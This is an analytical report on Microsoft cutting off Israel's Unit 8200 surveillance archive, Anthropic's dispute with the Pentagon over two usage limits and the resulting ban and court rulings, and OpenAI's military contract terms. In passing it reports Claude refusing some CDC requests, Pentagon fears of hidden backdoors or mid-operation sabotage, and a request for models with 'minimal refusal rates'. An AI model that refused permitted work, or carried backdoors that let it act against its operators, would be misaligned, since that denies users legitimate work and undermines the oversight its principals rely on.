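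The timing suggests that press coverage influenced Microsoft more than the employee campaign did. After about a year of campaigning, employees had obtained a review that cleared the company. The August press investigation led Microsoft to open a formal inquiry within nine days and cut services within seven weeks. Smith's memo thanked the Guardian and did not mention the protesters, though he was unlikely to credit people who had just occupied his office. But the journalists relied on sources inside Microsoft and on leaked company documents. Whether or not those sources belonged to the campaign, insiders seem to have achieved more by passing on evidence than by signing a petition.

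Microsoft also faced pressure from investors. In July 2025, 60 of them asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI, though their shares were worth only $80 million. European law probably worried the company more. The data was stored in the Netherlands, and IHRB describes the legal exposure there as a material risk that alarmed Microsoft. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that foreign courts might restrict cloud services to Israel on human rights grounds.

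The terms of service allowed Microsoft to suspend services quickly, without waiting for a contract to expire. They also help explain why it disabled the services it could connect to surveillance but kept selling software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. But the terms did not trigger the decision. The archive had grown for about three years even though, according to Smith, Microsoft had insisted on its rule against mass surveillance for more than two decades.

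### Where the data went

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, more than a month before Microsoft cut it off. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. Unnamed military officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up its data and that the cutoff did no operational damage, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the early transfer makes their account believable.

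The cut therefore ended Microsoft's part in the program, but the program itself probably continued. A lab that hosts its own AI model is in a somewhat stronger position, because customers can copy their recordings to another provider but can't copy the model, though they can still switch to a competitor's.

### Objections from both sides

Human rights groups thought the cut was far too narrow. In a letter made public in October 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies (Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025)). A campaigner in The Real News Network's *Microsoft cancels Israeli spy unit access after revolt* called the cut "by no means victory", since Microsoft had withdrawn a few services from a single unit. Dozens of Israeli army units had bought Microsoft's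 cloud services, but the company announced a cut only for the one that journalists had exposed. It also has not answered the Associated Press's questions about how its AI helped the military sort intelligence for choosing targets. Smith defended the remaining business by saying that Microsoft protects Israel and other countries in the region from cyberattacks, which is a good reason to keep the security work but not the rest.

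The opposite objection is that a supplier should not judge how an ally fights. After the first review, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared Microsoft to a tank manufacturer that tells a country at war what it may use the tanks for. Probasco was remarking on how new this was more than condemning it. The comparison is also imperfect because Microsoft, unlike a tank maker that has delivered its tanks, was storing the calls on its own machines, in a country with strict privacy law.

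Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees a need for some outside check on security agencies, since courts tend to defer to them in wartime. But Berger doubts that companies are well placed to provide it, and asks whether a firm that objects to a surveillance program should also worry about the agency's use of Word and Excel. If companies often cut off services in this way, security agencies might avoid private clouds altogether, especially foreign ones. Microsoft had not looked inside the archive, so it could not weigh the attacks that the archive may have prevented against the intrusion on millions of people. It did not have to, because the ministry had accepted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of civilians whatever the benefits.

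### Changes since the cut

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with the lawyers' findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes five areas of change. The most concrete is a channel, open since late 2025, for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, uses of technology they think break company policy. Microsoft is also revising how it reviews national security deals before signing and how it oversees employees with security clearances from certain foreign governments. It promises periodic checks on sensitive projects when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. Much of this was still in progress in June, and the document sets no threshold for cutting off a customer.

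It does not mention personnel either, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* pointed out. In May 2026 Microsoft had announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Local media linked the departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics, and several other managers reportedly left too. The subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France. The affair thus led to job losses among protesters in the United States and the managers closest to the customer.

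On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch privacy regulator to investigate Microsoft again, using internal documents from a whistleblower at the company (i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026)). The complaint concerns an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups say servers in the Netherlands process the app's tracking and identity checks, including selfies with a GPS location that permit holders send to confirm their return to the West Bank, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). A Microsoft spokesperson promised to look into the allegations and answer any questions from regulators, but said the company does not monitor customers' workloads for data protection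 reasons.

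## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it ran the servers, but Anthropic had no such control at the Pentagon, where its limits on the use of Claude existed only as contract terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up the last two of those limits, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in effect the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government then banned the company's products. Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the ban was lawful.

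### The limits Anthropic gave up and the two it kept

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how these models differ from the ordinary ones. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in that order on August 27.

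Commercial Claude has safety training, live safeguards that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker versions of these. Its monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If the Pentagon broke the usage policy, Anthropic would have no technical way to stop it and would probably not find out.

The policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. The two remaining bans dated from the start, and for a long time the Pentagon did not treat them as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work and signed the July 2025 contract.

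The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept the words "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions, according to its later court petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) summarizes.

That concession attracted much less attention than the refusal that followed, but it is the best evidence in this case that a military customer can loosen a lab's written rules. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and within months the company was ready to give up most of them. The concession covered only the government's version of Claude, however, and because the talks collapsed, it is unclear how much of it ever took effect.

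### Three months of emails

Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The court released the emails at the end of June. They suggest that the fight was more about who decides how the military uses a frontier model than about access to Claude, as Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic*.

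Amodei gave a separate reason for each limit. On weapons, he wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that a user might collect more information about Americans than intended. He proposed guardrails in a long email on January 15, saying that he based them on "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

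In the court's account, Michael mainly asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", and he mentioned the threat environment. He and Amodei traded draft clauses and complained about "noise" in the press. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

They later disagreed about a meeting on December 4. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him there that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both readings are fair, because a company that can grant an exception during an operation can also withhold one. For a commander this may be worse than a flat ban, because a ban lets planners know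 in advance what they cannot use.

The emails stayed courteous to the end, even after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a threat to the supply chain on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### From ultimatum to ban

The dispute was much less courteous in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon also had an alternative by late February. Warren's July letter cites a February 23 Axios report that xAI had agreed to put its model Grok on classified systems.

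Hegseth met Amodei the next day. An Anthropic executive who attended described the meeting, and the government did not dispute the account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply what national defense needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

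Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do safely, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them.

On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Over the following days, agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury and the Department of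 Veterans Affairs, began to shut off Claude.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. A day or two later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. In its view, Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability, but the designation went beyond what the law authorized.

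### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability, since nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon's case also has a practical side, because terms such as "mass surveillance" have no fixed meaning, and an officer who relies on Claude would have to guess how Anthropic's lawyers might read them. A military with a dozen AI suppliers could face a dozen sets of rules.

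Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that it creates uncertainty when a supplier of something the mission depends on keeps control over lawful uses of it. Outsiders filed more than a dozen briefs in the Washington appeal, and Thayer's was the only one supporting the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

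Anthropic's argument about weapons is that a model's maker knows best where the model fails. The Pentagon could in principle check this factual claim with the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires. The argument is a sound reason for a limit today but not for a permanent one, because a later Claude might be reliable enough.

The argument about surveillance is more vulnerable to the Pentagon's objection. Anthropic objects that the law permits too much. As Warren noted, the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A capable model could search and combine these records on a scale that no team of analysts could manage. But if the law is out of date, the usual remedy is for Congress to change it. A company that sets the missing limits by contract is making a political choice for everyone, even if the choice is a good one.

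Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either use. He added that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the two limits would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice. Anthropic was defending clauses that it could not monitor or enforce. Both sides seem to have cared most about the precedent for whether a supplier's limits can bind the military at all.

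No court has tried to settle that question. When Lin first blocked the ban in March, she wrote in her ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*) that the question was not hers to answer and that the Pentagon could choose any AI product it liked. The argument from accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does much less to explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a company that sells boots to the army could not buy it.

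### Whether Claude could fail in the middle of an operation

The official reason for the designation was the risk of sabotage. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed someone had crossed a red line. He called the company a "hostile party" and its model a black box that might contain backdoors.

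In the memo's main example, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. News reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael named no step that Anthropic took to prevent it.

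No one challenged Anthropic's sworn description of its technology. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before letting it replace the old one. In the district court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might secretly add something to the next version. At a July hearing described in *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), the government's lawyers said models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware.

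That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier lab. The government conceded this to Lin and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart.

In a more ordinary kind of failure, a model can refuse a request in the middle of an operation because of how its maker trained it, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Pentagon tests before installation should catch many such refusals, though not all. The "all lawful uses" clause that Hegseth demanded would not have removed them. It changes what the customer may do with a model, but the model's training stays the same unless the contract also requires the lab to retrain it.

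### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The case before Lin in San Francisco covered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and the designation under a 2010 procurement law. That law is aimed at an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise subvert it.

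Lin blocked all three measures in March and ruled against them in August. On the free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

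The evidence of motive came largely from the government itself. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The two limits had been in the contract terms for years, but the Pentagon first mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. Michael's "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its new model Mythos were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

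She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban. The Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. The designation also broke the 2010 law. The Pentagon had to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin noted that the record doesn't show which alternatives it weighed. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors. The government won on a few points, including Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against Trump's order.

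### The appeals court's ruling

The second case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned only the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

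On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the majority opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that manipulation under the law requires no bad motive.

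Anthropic argued that it cannot access a model once it is installed. The majority answered that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". It needs new versions, which Anthropic trains. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

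Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

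Henderson's reading seems better. Every AI lab shapes its model's behavior in training, and every software company decides what its next version will do. If that counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the Pentagon could designate almost any supplier it disagrees with. The majority's reading does account for the 2018 law's broader wording, and a system that fails because of a well-meant restriction can still get soldiers killed. But the Pentagon can avoid that danger by not buying the system.

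The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

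Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view. He threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the clause, which implies that accepting it would have prevented the designation. Lin inferred from a government brief that signing would not have protected the company, because the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, but that inference is weaker evidence than the threat's plain terms. Her finding is more persuasive about the other measures, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. A refusal to sign a Pentagon contract does not explain a permanent government-wide ban or a boycott by private companies. Anthropic's refusal probably triggered the punishment, and its public criticism probably explains why the punishment was so broad.

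On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that the Pentagon skipped notice that Congress required, and that an American company has received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do. It also says that the majority ignored Hegseth's own words about Anthropic's ideology. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. For now, both the designation under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling striking down other measures remain in effect.

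### Where the military's work went

On May 1, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model. The agreements allow "lawful operational use". Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight companies had received narrower language than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. If one had, the Pentagon's objection would seem to be more about Anthropic than about principle. She also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits.

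Replacing Claude took about as long as the Pentagon had allowed. Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved roughly 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Palantir had switched its work on Maven months earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Michael repeated that the military needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

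The United States was at war with Iran during part of this transition. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans made the final decisions. Claude may well have been among those tools, because Pentagon offices had until about the end of the summer to remove it, but its role in the war remains unclear.

The refusal therefore did little to restrict what the military can do with AI. It moved the work to suppliers that, as far as outsiders can tell, accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected. Like Google with Maven, Anthropic kept its own norm but lost whatever influence it had over the program. It had less influence to lose than Google did, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

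Refusing cost Anthropic much more than it had cost Google. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its income from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

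These figures matter more to other labs than the lost Pentagon contract. A lab deciding whether to hold a red line now has to consider its civilian customers too, some of whom also sell to the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Even if Anthropic eventually wins everything in court, a competitor might reasonably prefer to avoid years of litigation.

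The government has continued to deal with Anthropic. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. Anthropic's bargaining power seems to have come from a model that agencies wanted, and this may be why it was able to refuse. A lab with a weaker product would find it harder to refuse.

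### The commitment to pause

In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to stop developing stronger models, whatever its competitors did, if its safety measures fell behind. The timing may lead readers to suspect that the Pentagon influenced the decision.

Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it would help no one if one lab stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead. This explanation fits the change, although a company has an interest in presenting such a decision as forced on it. As competitors caught up, keeping the promise would have put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, with or without a military customer.

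Little else connects the decision to the Pentagon. The negotiations Lin describes were about what the military could do with Claude, while the commitment was about when Anthropic would stop building new models. In his memo, Michael complains about contract terms, an approval role, press statements and the question about the operation abroad, but the passages Lin quotes do not mention a pause. Anthropic also rejected the Pentagon's central demand that week, under threat of losing billions of dollars. If it had been willing to give up safety norms to settle the dispute with Hegseth, the two usage limits would have been the obvious ones to offer.

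An indirect influence is harder to rule out. A military that depends on regular new versions of a model has reason to dislike a supplier that has promised to stop making them, and Katsas's remark about systems "trapped in amber" shows how important that need can be. Anthropic's managers could have seen this without anyone at the Pentagon raising it. Comparing Anthropic with Google, OpenAI and xAI does little to settle the question, because all three also held Pentagon contracts. Competition is still the more likely cause, because the Pentagon asked repeatedly and in writing for the usage restrictions to be removed, but no public evidence shows that it ever asked Anthropic to give up the pause.

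## OpenAI's path from a ban on military use to classified networks

On February 27, 2026, hours after the government banned Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Just over two years earlier, OpenAI's usage policy had prohibited military use altogether. OpenAI says it kept the two limits that Anthropic fought for and added a third. The contract wording it has released partly supports this claim on surveillance, but adds almost nothing to existing rules on autonomous weapons. For those, OpenAI relies on technical controls that outsiders cannot inspect.

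### How the ban ended

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page and dropped the second example without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

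OpenAI first said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It then cited its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. That uncertainty would justify an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. Its spokesperson would not tell The Intercept whether the remaining rule against harm covered all military use.

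Two outside experts predicted fairly well where the policy change would lead. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, said the new policy replaced a clear prohibition with "flexibility and compliance with the law". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower word "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not build the weapons.

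The ban had been weaker in practice than on paper. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, employees later revealed that while the ban was in force, the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a license to the technology. Even so, OpenAI loosened a written rule and openly gave its wish to do defense work as a reason, which few labs have done.

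### The first contracts

OpenAI won its prototype contract in June 2025, a month before the Pentagon announced the other three labs' deals. OpenAI presented it as an administrative pilot that would help get health care to service members, analyze purchasing data and support cyber defense. Every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's notice described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that software agents would take over mundane tasks.

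The contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the contract database HigherGov lists a potential value of just under $2 million. According to HigherGov, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, signed a separate one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes it as the company's largest public payout from the federal government. Public databases can miss a lot, especially classified work. But if these figures are roughly right, OpenAI did not loosen its rules for the money it was already earning from the Pentagon.

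On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that serves 3 million civilian and military personnel (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The classified agreement followed less than three weeks later. OpenAI said it had not taken on classified work before then because its safeguards were not ready.

### Three limits and the contract wording

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first announced the agreement on X. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and the use of force, that it "reflects them in law and policy", and that OpenAI had "put them into" the agreement. This wording did not make clear whether the agreement limited the Pentagon beyond existing law and policy.

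The company published three red lines and excerpts from the contract the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpts begin with a general permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". More specific clauses follow, and OpenAI and the Pentagon added to them on March 2.

| OpenAI's published limit | Contract wording of February 27 | Addition of March 2 |
|---|---|---|
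| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | None |
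| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | None |

The weapons clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. No law requires it, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise without controlling the weapon, so it is debatable whether the clause ever applies. At most, it turns a violation of the Pentagon's own policy into a breach of contract, which would give OpenAI grounds to terminate. The clause does not let OpenAI object to a fully autonomous weapon that the Pentagon has properly approved.

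The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap. OpenAI gives a "social credit" system as an example of what it wants to prevent, but the clause covers only decisions that already require human approval under existing rules.

Another sentence requires the military to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deployment. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, which could matter now that the White House has ordered a rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen its limits. That is plausible for the testing requirement, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, and the general permission refers to "applicable law". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law"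 to mean the law at the time of signing. *All Lawful Use*, published on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous contributors who consulted an expert in national security law, called that a highly non-standard interpretation.

The February wording on surveillance also mostly repeated existing duties. It promised compliance with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and similar authorities, and with the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in domestic law enforcement. None of these stops the government from buying data about Americans from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that letting AI analyze enough purchased data may amount to mass surveillance and is currently legal (*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). The Astral Codex Ten contributors warn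 that a model could search everyone's messages and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

### What the March amendment added

Customers and commentators objected loudly to the deal. Altman wrote in an internal memo, which he also posted publicly, that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Fortune (2026) reported. The new clauses, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also published, prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data.

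This is the only released clause that clearly restricts the Pentagon more than the law does. It is also awkward for the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute, because officials accepted a limit on a lawful use within days of banning a company that had insisted on one. The wording made this easier by presenting the limit as something "the Department understands" the contract to mean already, so officials could say they had conceded nothing.

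The clause still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for data on Americans that an agency collects while watching foreigners. The law often lets the agency keep that data and search it for particular people. The clause does seem to cover personal data the Pentagon did not buy, since the word "including" makes purchased data only an example, though *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* suggests that the Pentagon may use any such data. The unclear meaning of "surveillance" is a bigger problem. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asked OpenAI to define "mass domestic surveillance" and to say which forms of it the company believes the law permits.

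OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement, but the clauses it quoted do not include that assurance. Poulson points out that the Cyber Command contract was active when OpenAI made this statement. The contract does not contradict the statement, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But one officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, so the two are less separate than many readers of the statement would have assumed.

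Altman announced no change on autonomous weapons, as RANE's *OpenAI to amend deal with Pentagon amid backlash* (2026) noted.

### What OpenAI can block from its own servers

The agreement covers only models in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI's better argument on weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. The Astral Codex Ten contributors reply that a model in a data center could steer a weapon remotely, as human drone pilots do. They are right in principle, although delays and jamming would make this a poor way to control a weapon in its last seconds of flight. A cloud model could also choose the target hours earlier. The cloud-only rule therefore excludes some autonomous weapons but not all.

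OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the safeguards around the model, and that it will run and update classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden uses. If it may block a lawful use that crosses a red line, its limits are much stronger than the contract wording suggests, and stronger than Anthropic's. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, concludes that OpenAI's control of the cloud and safeguards may constrain the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted.

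OpenAI has not released the text that gives it this power. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has suggested that the company can block some lawful uses, but Hegseth had just told Anthropic that no vendor would ever hold a veto. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier's rights depend on how the government bought the product, the type of contract and its terms. OpenAI's original contract is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form exempt from most federal procurement rules. The two sides were therefore free to include a right to block uses, but nobody can assume from standard clauses that they did.

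The White House order of June 2026 makes the power even more doubtful, because it prohibits material modifications without the government's approval. If an updated OpenAI classifier began to reject target lists, an official could reasonably call the update a material modification.

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One of them, labeled "P00003", updates the 2025 prototype contract. It lists the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver, and defines them as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify what kinds of requests the models should stop refusing.

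OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. A spokesperson told The Intercept, for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Several facts fit poorly with that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the refusal clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew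 the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", offered to investigate and then stopped replying.

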